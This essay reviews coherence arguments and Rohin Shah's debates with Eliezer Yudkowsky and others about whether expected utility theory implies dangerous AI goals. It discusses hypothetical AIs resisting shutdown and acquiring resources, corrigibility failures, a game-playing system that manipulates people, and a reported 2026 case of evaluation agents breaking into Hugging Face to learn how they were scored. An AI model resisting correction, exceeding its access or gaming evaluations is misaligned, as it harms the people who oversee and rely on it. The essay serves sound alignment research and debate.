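# Rohin Shah on coherence arguments, and his 2021–22 dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky

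## What coherence arguments say, and who is disagreeing

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes, and an expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices can't be described as maximizing expected utility will do worse, by its own preferences, than it could have done. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s, and since about 2007 people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence have applied it to machines that did not yet exist.

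People disagree about whether a theorem about rational choice predicts how an advanced AI will behave. Some readers concluded that it does, and that a capable enough AI must pursue goals in ways that endanger people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this does not follow, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. In November 2021 he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had done much to spread coherence arguments, why he was so confident of catastrophe.

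### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers onions to pineapple on its pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It holds a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay one cent for any swap to a topping it likes better. A trader offers pineapple for the mushrooms, and the agent pays a cent. The trader offers onions for the pineapple, and the agent pays a second cent. Then the trader offers mushrooms for the onions, and the agent pays a third. It now has the kind of slice it started with and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

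The pizza example comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017), where only the first swap costs a penny, so the agent loses one cent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) uses fruit instead and charges for all three swaps, which changes only the amount lost. In both versions the agent follows what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, because making no swaps and keeping its money would have been better in one respect and worse in none. The argument does not imply that any topping is better than another, since any of the six strict rankings of the three would prevent the loss.

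Yudkowsky also works through the Allais paradox, which is harder to dismiss than circular preferences because it catches ordinary people. Most experimental subjects choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Let U be utility, with U($0) = 0. The first choice requires U($1M) > 0.9 × U($5M). The second requires 0.45 × U($5M) > 0.5 × U($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5M) > U($1M), which contradicts the first inequality.

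A simple game turns the inconsistency into a loss. A switch selects one of two prizes, a certain million or a 90% chance of five million, and starts on the certain million. The player will receive the selected prize if a coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the flip, the player is comparing a 50% chance of one million with a 45% chance of five million, and so pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, the player is now comparing a certain million with a 90% chance of five million, and pays another cent to move the switch back. If it lands heads, the player has lost one cent for nothing. This money pump requires some shortsightedness, since a player who foresaw the second payment could refuse the first. Yudkowsky offers such cases as intuitive demonstrations and leaves the proofs to the mathematical literature.

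### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The result that writers on AI cite most often is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, or VNM theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a fixed probability for each. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The pizza agent breaks this axiom.
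- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third thing to the same gamble with Y in X's place. The Allais subjects break this one.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, with good enough odds of X, beats having Y for sure, and some gamble with bad enough odds loses to it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

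EU(L) = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences, as the pizza example shows. If a consistent agent ranks onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms last, we can give onions a utility of 1 and mushrooms 0. We then find the gamble between onions and mushrooms that the agent likes exactly as much as a sure slice of pineapple. If that gamble has a 60% chance of onions, pineapple gets a utility of 0.6. The agent will therefore keep its pineapple if offered a coin flip between onions and mushrooms, which is worth only 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to each would describe the same choices.

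The utility function describes the agent's choices, and the agent need not store any numbers or calculate with them. Exploitation appears in neither the theorem's axioms nor its conclusion. The philosopher Elliott Thornley built a long critique on this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley observes that getting from "cannot be exploited" to "maximizes expected utility" takes a separate money pump for each axiom, and that each pump rests on its own assumptions.

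Some of the pumps are weak. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, found no pump for continuity in the literature. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to escape a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Completeness is more contested. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg, so they cannot be indifferent between the two. Thornley argues that an agent with such gaps in its preferences can avoid every pump designed to exploit them by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Bales suspects the completeness pump still works when the aim is to predict an AI's behavior.

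### From "will not be exploitable" to "will be dangerous"

Laid out in full, the inference from rational choice to dangerous AI has five steps.

1. An agent that nobody can describe as an expected utility maximizer is exploitable: some series of choices will cost it things it values and give it nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximizer.
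4. An expected utility maximizer will show goal-directed behavior, steering toward some outcome across changing circumstances, and will take up instrumental subgoals, aims such as survival or resources that help with almost any final goal.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will, by default, resist being switched off or corrected and will compete with people for resources.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the full argument in "The Basic AI Drives", a paper he presented in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however the system was built. Such a system has reason to improve its own code, because an improvement benefits it for the rest of its existence. He then cites the expected utility theorem, in his version of which an agent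 that doesn't act as if maximizing expected utility loses resources with no compensating benefit. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. A machine inspecting its own design could look for every possible weakness and remove those that were easy enough to fix, and the limit of that process is the rational agent of economics.

Omohundro illustrates the consequences with a chess robot. It will protect its utility function, since a future version with other goals would play less chess. (He allows for three odd exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers.) It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also acquire space, energy and matter, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now. He concludes that without very careful design, the robot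 will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

This argument assumes a goal from the start, in its definition of an intelligent system. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later summarized the case for self-protection by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. This uses no utility theory. Neither does the corresponding passage of *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which argues that most goals would set a superintelligent agent against human interests because "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". So if an AI has a goal about the state of the world, the case for dangerous subgoals has some force without any money pumps. The coherence argument would add something if it could show that the AI must have such a goal, but Shah argued that it does not show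 this.

The claim that an advanced AI will not be exploitable also needs support. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, points out that a proof that irrational agents lose assets does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what would have to be true for the threat of loss to change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, and the losses it would realistically face must be large enough to matter to it. It must treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that a series of trades it welcomed must have been good for it. It must also be able to alter its own preferences.

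Bales offers company boards as a counterexample. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A board of these three, voting by majority, has circular preferences, yet firms with boards like this survive in tough markets. To exploit these circular preferences, an outsider would have to know them and control the things the board wants, and anyone in that position has easier ways to take advantage of the board. Bales concludes that exploitability pushes advanced AI toward approximately maximizing expected utility, most strongly in situations where exploitation is a real risk. That conclusion seems right, but it is much weaker than step 3.

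Yudkowsky's essay covers the first three steps and hedges the third. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine is much smarter than its observers, they will not be able to spot where it goes in circles, so it will look coherent to them. He ends by calling probabilities and expected utility the one obvious candidate for how such a machine would appear, at least approximately, "by default and barring special cases". The essay does not discuss danger, except perhaps in a further-reading entry about strategies on which capable agents tend to converge.

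Whether Yudkowsky ever meant coherence to establish the conclusion about danger is therefore disputed. Thornley lists the essay among the works that make the mistaken claim about coherence theorems, and remarks that authors who make it typically go on to predict resistance to shutdown and a drive for power. Bales credits Yudkowsky as an inspiration for the argument but warns that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. Yudkowsky certainly believed in the danger, but the essay stops at step 3, so his reasons for expecting disaster have to come from elsewhere.

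### The participants and the transcripts

Shah wrote his 2018 post as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and later joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In April 2018 he had started the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a weekly digest of new research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The newsletter reached 173 numbered issues and made him one of the field's most regular reviewers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that is one of the oldest organizations working on the risks of advanced AI.

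Their dialogue is part of MIRI's series, the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. MIRI opened several Discord chat channels where people who disagreed could debate in writing, then released the complete logs. The first post, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), begins on September 5 of that year with Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, moderated. Shah, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and several others joined later. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages to make the exchange easier to follow, and removed only the names of people who did not want to be cited.

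The result is closer to a recording than to a pair of position papers. In a note added before publication, Yudkowsky admits that he came with guesses about where the other side was stuck while Ngo came with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's replies look evasive and the answers come later. He also asks readers not to report any one point as his "main" argument, because what he argues changes drastically with what the other person already finds obvious. His replies to Shah are best read the same way, as answers to one particular doubt about why anyone should expect an advanced AI to end up with a misaligned goal, meaning one its makers did not intend.

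## The 2018 post: any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah disputes the fourth of the five steps from rational choice to dangerous AI. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he grants that an AI much smarter than people will look to them like an expected utility maximizer. But he argues that every possible agent looks like one, so looking like one doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals, gathers resources or resists shutdown.

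### One utility function for every policy

Shah starts from an agent's policy, a complete rule for which action it takes after any given history of observations and actions. For any policy at all, we can write down a utility function that the policy maximizes:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible. For example, an agent that always does A scores 3 over a three-step episode. Doing B at the second step would reduce the total to 2, and doing B at every step would reduce it to 0. The agent therefore maximizes U, whatever A is and whatever its consequences.

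A commenter who had co-written the paper Shah cites for this construction found a gap in it. Suppose that doing B first stretches the episode from three steps to ten. An agent that does B once and then returns to A misses the first point but collects 1 at each of the nine remaining steps. Its total of 9 exceeds the 3 earned by always doing A, so always doing A no longer maximizes U. The fix is to keep utility at 0 for the rest of the episode once the agent departs from the policy. Opening with B then earns 0, switching to B at the second step earns 1, and always doing A still earns 3. Shah accepted the correction and said he had been assuming an endless episode, where either version works.

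Shah answers the worry that this makes the VNM theorem empty by pointing out that most of its axioms concern gambles. Someone who watches a fixed policy play out in a predictable world sees only one history happen, never a choice between gambles. Ranking that history above the rest gives transitive preferences. In a later exchange, Shah granted that calling something an expected utility maximizer rules some things out if we also know how it would have behaved in other circumstances. He thought this might affect the post's title but not his main point, that coherence alone, with no assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, does not imply danger from AI.

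### The twitching robot

Shah gives three examples of agents without goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximizes its own version of U, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them. Anything the robot values is hard to name, and so is anything a trader would be taking from it.

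A commenter wondered whether the robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but his robot is a random number generator connected to motors and isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, we say its utility function assigned a 1 to breaking down at that exact moment. We derive the function from the behavior afterward, so it is useless for predicting what the robot will do next.

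None of these agents seems intelligent, and the worry was about intelligent ones. Shah replies that such an agent could have an excellent model of the world, including detailed knowledge of how to bring about different outcomes, and simply not act on it. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build this agent, but that conclusion relies on facts about the people who build machines, and he is disputing the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone.

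He applies the same reasoning to the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A function could give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the others, but wrongly give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That error could lead to a stubbed toe but not a catastrophe. The warning is sound for functions that get some high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. These functions lead to goal-directed behavior, so Shah would restate the warning to be about slightly wrong goals.

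### Histories and snapshots

The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. Shah's U ranges over universe-histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and this permits a much wider range of preferences. If the pizza agent cares only about which slice it ends up with, it has simply lost three cents, but if it cares about histories, it may have wanted exactly that sequence of slices and thought three cents a fair price. People often have such preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has not been tricked by the airline.

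Several commenters proposed defining the utility function only over world states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time, and excluding histories. One observed that Yudkowsky's examples are all about states. Shah replied that the VNM theorem works with either choice, so choosing states needs a separate justification. Plausible reasons are that people want agents that achieve things, or that training favors such agents. Given a reason like these, Shah already expects goal-directed behavior and no longer needs his construction.

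He also doubted that states would be enough, unless they are very coarse snapshots that record only features humans care about. That seems right, since a sufficiently detailed snapshot contains traces of everything that led up to it, so a utility function over such snapshots can reward almost any past. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions his post relied on but stood by its general argument.

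Shah later proposed a thought experiment for readers who found the construction too clever. It involves an AI in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But that AI never faces a gamble, so the VNM theorem requires only that its preferences be transitive, and nobody would try to derive a catastrophe from transitivity alone.

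Shah reads the theorem as a result about compact description. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and describing an arbitrary agent's choices takes an entry for each pair. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers determine its choices among all of them. Whether the agent is dangerous depends on which outcomes it ranks high, and the axioms don't settle this because they allow the numbers to be anything.

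### What Shah concedes

In the 2018 post, Shah expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. His next post discussed whether humans will build goal-directed agents. In a review of his own work a year later, he wrote that they probably will, but that the VNM theorem and similar arguments do not support that prediction. Some readers had objected that economic pressure favors such agents. Shah had never argued that advanced AI would lack goals, and he considered their point compatible with the post.

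When Shah wrote the 2018 series, he did not think that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results, would be enough to produce general AI. He later thought this more likely, and became more inclined to expect powerful systems with goals. He called it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that deep reinforcement learning would lead to strongly goal-directed systems. This raised his estimate of the danger but did not change the post's argument.

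### Did anyone hold the view he attacked?

One reviewer accepted the mathematics but said it didn't refute Yudkowsky, who had claimed only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximization is the right model of it. Shah replied in his retrospective that it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in his essay and talks, because readers come away believing it. He had often heard people argue from superintelligence to the VNM axioms and then to human extinction without explaining where the goals come from.

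The reviewer seems to be right about the essay, which draws no conclusion about danger, and Shah is right that the gap was easy to miss. He later noticed that one talk that gives this impression does state that its AI is programmed with "objects of concern". That phrase contains the whole assumption about goals, but a listener could easily overlook it.

The same reviewer raised a harder problem. Protecting the world from dangerous AI may require long and sophisticated plans, and making such plans is close to what being goal-directed means. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes for people to follow and seeks no resources for itself. The reviewer answered that Google Maps works inside a model its makers gave it, whereas a general intelligence builds its own model of the world, and any good enough model will show that resources are useful. Neither persuaded the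 other. They disagreed about whether a system can be good at planning without having a drive to carry out its plans, and coherence arguments do not address that question.

### Simplicity and typical goals

Ronny Fernandez agreed that the argument was technically sound but thought it missed a connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he proposed that a system is goal-directed when modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. Efficiency might mean less time and computation for the person predicting, or a shorter computer program. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over is short. One that simulates the world, scores every possible consequence and outputs "twitch" is much longer and predicts no better. A chess program, by contrast, is far easier to predict by asking what a player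 who wanted to win would do than by tracing the code by hand. Fernandez expected most systems more intelligent than us to resemble the chess program, and to seek computing power and survival.

Shah answered that this proves too much. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing some goal, but that doesn't mean laptops might take over. This is a good objection to the version that depends on who is predicting, but a weaker one to the version about program length, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop presumably doesn't refer to goals. Another commenter objected that to apply the test to a proposed AI design, we would have to work out how the design behaves, and then we could check directly whether it will deceive us. Shah saw no conflict with his post, because he wanted people to base their case for AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization,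 and Fernandez had done so.

Alex Turner's theorems, which came up in the comments on Shah's post, concern reward functions drawn at random. For most of these functions, a far-sighted agent's best policy steers toward parts of the future that keep more final states within reach. Functions that make twitching optimal exist but are rare. This comes closer than the VNM theorem to an argument for danger, but it also adds a premise, that rewards attach to states. Turner acknowledged the objection that people do not pick reward functions at random, though he thought it mattered little.

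### Coherence as a pressure

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the most substantial reply. She observes that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, and that a consideration can change how likely a behavior is without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit it. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the quarrel ends.

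Her example of an AI in the second condition is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. Some utility function fits these choices perfectly. But if the assistant just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, both it and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace argues that such changes will usually leave an agent pursuing roughly the same goals with less waste, and will rarely turn it into a twitcher. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years.

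Shah replied that she had mistaken his target. Her argument works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, but then the goals were there from the start. He doubted that expert systems, or the language model GPT-3, cared about anything. They then distinguished between having goals weakly, with some drive toward something at least some of the time, and having them strongly, with consistent and effective pursuit. Coherence gives an agent with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place. Shah thought the usual case for AI risk had too little support at that step. Grace wrote up the discussion for AI Impacts, describing a "non-zero pressure" toward coherence that arguably also favors goals, given some minimal goal-directedness to begin with. Shah said the write-up looked good to him.

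Ngo was less satisfied, and commented on Grace's essay that she had no account of an agent's inner preferences except through its behavior, so Shah's construction applied again. He compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but no doctor could design an artificial liver by maximizing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it told doctors whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use, but objected to people designing minds with a concept that has no clear meaning at the level of a mind's parts. His objection limits what Grace can predict about any particular AI, but her gym example still holds, because anyone who knows what the owner wanted can see the waste.

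Rob Bensinger suggested a smaller fix in the same discussion. Shah had written in the title that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behavior, but "imply" can mean "make likely" in ordinary speech. The post now uses "entail" instead.

### Thornley's earlier objection

Shah did not dispute the first step of the inference, but Thornley does. Besides the VNM theorem, Thornley reviewed the other results that people cite as coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, for instance, show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they do not constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

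Shah's claim that every agent maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences maximizes none, because Shah is describing behavior and Thornley is describing preferences. Someone who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album still takes one of them, and a utility function over histories can be fitted to that choice afterward. But no utility function over prizes can capture the fact that they still couldn't have ranked the two if a dollar had been added to the egg.

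Bales suspects that the completeness money pump works well enough for predicting AI behavior. This is the natural reply to Thornley, but it doesn't affect Shah's argument. Even if every money pump worked, the agent's consistent preferences could still be for a sequence of twitches.

### The 2026 thread

The post drew new comments in 2026. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, called the objection a complete misunderstanding of how the argument works in practice. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning in almost any environment scores an AI on later outcomes, so a strategy that goes in circles scores badly and training removes it. Natural selection removes such strategies in animals too. An infinite preference for histories full of circular trades is possible in theory, but training would remove it.

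The comment cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to the comment, the attack succeeded because training had given the agents something better than arbitrary preferences about each local decision.

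Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent of that kind will seek resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the argument needs the first part. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe that part, so the earlier comment had supplied the premise it denied was missing. The commenter who replied also strongly expects future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but stresses that no theorem guarantees this, and therefore sees room for safer designs.

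The reply is correct about the logic, and Shah had come to expect goals from deep reinforcement learning years earlier. The comment is still useful because it explains where goals would come from, and people can check a claim about training. Another participant thought Shah's title had misled many readers, since developers already train their systems roughly to maximize reward. Someone else defended the title, arguing that if "coherent" means effective at bringing about future outcomes, then goal-directedness follows, but only because the definition already includes it.

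The break-in is evidence for the premise about training, though people disagree about how to read it. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes explanations of the attack that appeal to instrumental subgoals, because the concept may be too murky to have predicted anything. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the incident fits a pattern he had already noticed in current models, where the part that talks to users and seems eager to obey them does not control the part that writes code. If so, the link to coherence is more complicated, because the agents pursued an outcome effectively even though their parts did not share a single set of preferences.

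## The dialogue of November 2021: why expect a misaligned goal?

On November 6, 2021, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft newsletter summary of their September debate. The discussion it started ran on Discord that day, the next day and November 13, and MIRI published the log in February 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah's draft reduced Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe to four steps:

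1. People will keep improving AI until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of thinking people can. Then either some careless developer destroys the world, or someone first uses an AI for a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe.
2. Either outcome requires plans with an enormous effect on the world. The simplest way to produce such plans is consequentialist reasoning: forecasting results, anticipating obstacles and searching for routes around them. A long list of shallow heuristics will probably not be enough.
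3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that reason this way. The selection doesn't determine what goals the plans serve, and most goals lead to subgoals, such as survival and power, that would end in human extinction.
4. No method that anyone has proposed prevents this.

Yudkowsky corrected some of Shah's wording. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe unless someone finds a way to constrain the goals, but Yudkowsky preferred "by default" because he didn't want to rule out other kinds of solution.

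These steps don't use money pumps or the VNM theorem. The planning ability comes from training, and the danger comes from instrumental subgoals, as with Omohundro's chess robot. Coherence matters only at the last step, where Yudkowsky used it to explain why one proposed remedy, an AI that lets people correct it, is so hard to build.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that people will build systems capable of it. By November 13 he could say exactly where he disagreed with Yudkowsky. He would be very pessimistic if superintelligence were coming soon, if it would pursue a misaligned goal by default, and if nobody had a realistic way to prevent that, but he doubted the second and third conditions.

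### Asking for particulars

Yudkowsky opened by complaining that optimism about AI survives only while people stay abstract. Someone who says that an AI will "just help humans" can imagine it handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He wanted to know what a safely limited AI could actually do for alignment research. Shah offered three uses:

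- An AI assistant could inspect a neural network, experiment on it and give its neurons names that people understand.
- It could also work out the circuits those neurons form and rewrite the network as readable Python code.
- It could search for inputs on which another AI would do something people rate as bad. Developers could train on those inputs or use them as a test.

Yudkowsky said he could invent any number of such ideas himself and would expect about 5% of them to work. But he argued that seeing more of what happens inside a network would only give us stronger evidence that our systems were planning to kill us, without giving us a way to stop them. This is a fair reply to the first two uses. Shah pointed out that the third use changes the system, but Yudkowsky counted it among the training tricks he had always expected people to try and had never expected to be enough. He may be right,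 depending on whether training against bad behavior removes its cause or only its visible signs. Shah concluded that their real disagreement was about how hard alignment is.

Shah had the same complaint about stories of doom. He could easily imagine a misaligned superintelligence designing a lethal pathogen, but he found the stories vague about how anyone had built the superintelligence and why its goal was wrong enough to cause extinction.

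### A game player that answers email

Yudkowsky's example was a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being told the rules. In his story, its developers train it on every video game, on predicting text and images, on computer puzzles and on simple physical tasks with robots and webcams. While they argue about whether to let it trade stocks, it starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them. It has learned to plan by playing the games and learned about people from the text, and it now works out that people affect some of its problems. Yudkowsky saw no great difference between working this out and learning how Goombas, the walking mushrooms in Super Mario Brothers, affect what appears on the screen. DeepMind recognizes the warning sign but can only suppress it, while AGI keeps getting easier for others to build.

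Shah thought all this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so fast. He asked why the developers couldn't train the system to do what a human would call the right thing. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can train an AI on the dangerous tasks themselves. If developers ask a superintelligence for a billion nanosystems and plan to mark the lethal ones as bad, the first lethal one kills everyone who could mark it. Even if the developers survived, they might have no good examples to reward, or no way to tell good ones from bad.

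The remaining option is to train the system on safe tasks. Shah suggested showing it a tweet, an email or another message, having it write a reply, and asking the user whether the reply was good. The system is too weak at this stage to do harm or to fool the user. Yudkowsky objected that a pivotal act would be nothing like answering email, and that the system's thinking would also have changed by then. Shah replied that a new situation doesn't guarantee failure. For example, robots trained to drive only blue cars wouldn't necessarily drive red ones badly.

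Yudkowsky granted this, since humans evolved on the savannah and can work in the vacuum of space. But he made a more specific prediction: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Corrigibility here means that an AI is motivated not to resist correction or shutdown, even when its makers built it wrongly. Shah was not confident that the email scheme was safe or that it was unsafe, and he wanted to know why Yudkowsky was so sure that optimization would generalize and corrigibility would not.

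Soares gave the clearest answer the next day. He argued that training constantly reinforces habits of thought that bring success across many domains, because they are useful in every problem an AI faces. The particular values we want it to have, he said, are not built into those problems, have no simple boundary, and are much further from what training rewards. Shah replied that a lot of human values are built into predicting text from the internet, and that training on human feedback isn't far removed from values. Soares has a good reason to expect competence to be more robust than the values we want, but he doesn't show that those values will fail. Shah's reply also makes the difference smaller for systems that learn from human writing.

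When they returned to the example on November 13, Yudkowsky said that a MuZero-like system would remove humans for the same reason it stomps on a Goomba, because it has a goal and they are in the way. Shah agreed, provided the goal was misaligned, and asked what the goal would be. Yudkowsky could say only that it would be something that had happened to match the training score tolerably well. He doubted that he could have predicted human desires just from knowing that natural selection rewards reproduction. Shah accepted that the lack of a good concrete story doesn't make us safe. Yudkowsky hoped that Redwood Research, an AI safety lab that was trying to train a language model to produce nonviolent output, might show what a network learns instead of the intended rule.

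### Shutdown and expected utility

Yudkowsky was confident that corrigibility would fail, partly because MIRI had tried and failed to describe it mathematically. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. The paper looks for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown without trying to cause it.

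Suppose an AI expects 10 units of utility from finishing its task. If shutdown is worth 0, it gains by disabling the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button. If shutdown is worth exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere either way, but also no reason to keep the button working. In the dialogue, Soares listed other failures, including an AI that would bet at unreasonable odds that nobody will shut it down. He compared the tension between corrigibility and effective planning to valuing two oranges at one apple and one apple at one orange. He said MIRI had hoped to show that the tension was only superficial, but had failed.

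This is a coherence argument, though it has a narrower conclusion than the one Shah attacked in 2018. The conclusion is that if an advanced AI plans effectively toward any goal, a willingness to be corrected will be hard to combine with that planning. It isn't an argument that the AI will have a bad goal.

Shah thought MIRI had made the problem harder by imposing corrigibility from outside on a system that already had a goal. He asked whether the goal itself could be corrigible, and offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as an example. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the score for both, but the robot doesn't know that function at first.

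Such a robot has reasons to ask questions and to be careful. Suppose the human would value a plan at either +10 or −20, and the robot assigns probability p to +10. Acting at once has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Asking first reduces the value by 1 but lets the robot drop the plan if the human says no, so it is worth 10p − 1. A robot that maximizes expected utility will therefore ask at p = 0.6, where acting is worth −2 and asking is worth 5, but will act without asking at p = 0.99, where acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 8.9.

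Yudkowsky and Soares objected to that disappearance. If the robot's assumptions about how behavior reveals values are right, it ends up wanting what we want, and nobody needs to correct it. If they are wrong, it becomes confident in the wrong goal and stops accepting correction just when correction matters. Yudkowsky said that he too would ask questions and act cautiously if he woke up in an alien world, even though he is not corrigible. Soares distinguished three reasons why a weak young AI might accept a correction: it is corrigible, it is pursuing goodness and finds the correction informative, or it is pursuing something else and accepts the correction to avoid being shut down. Only the corrigible one will still accept corrections when it is old and strong.

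They were right about CIRL, and a published result already supported them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Shah conceded that a mature CIRL agent would not let people shut it down. He also realized that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean a process by which an AI learns what its users want. Yudkowsky, who had invented the concept and picked the name from several suggestions, meant a way to survive mistakes.

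Both sides then agreed that an agent can maximize expected utility while learning what is good. Yudkowsky had never thought otherwise; he thought achieving this was hard for other reasons. Shah also asked whether a smarter version of Soares could plan how to help an alien civilization while deferring to the aliens. Soares said he would be able to but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah took this to mean that the danger lies in the planner's motives, and Soares agreed that aiming a powerful optimizer is the hard part. An agent can therefore be coherent and have a good goal, though coherence may make it harder to recover from a bad one.

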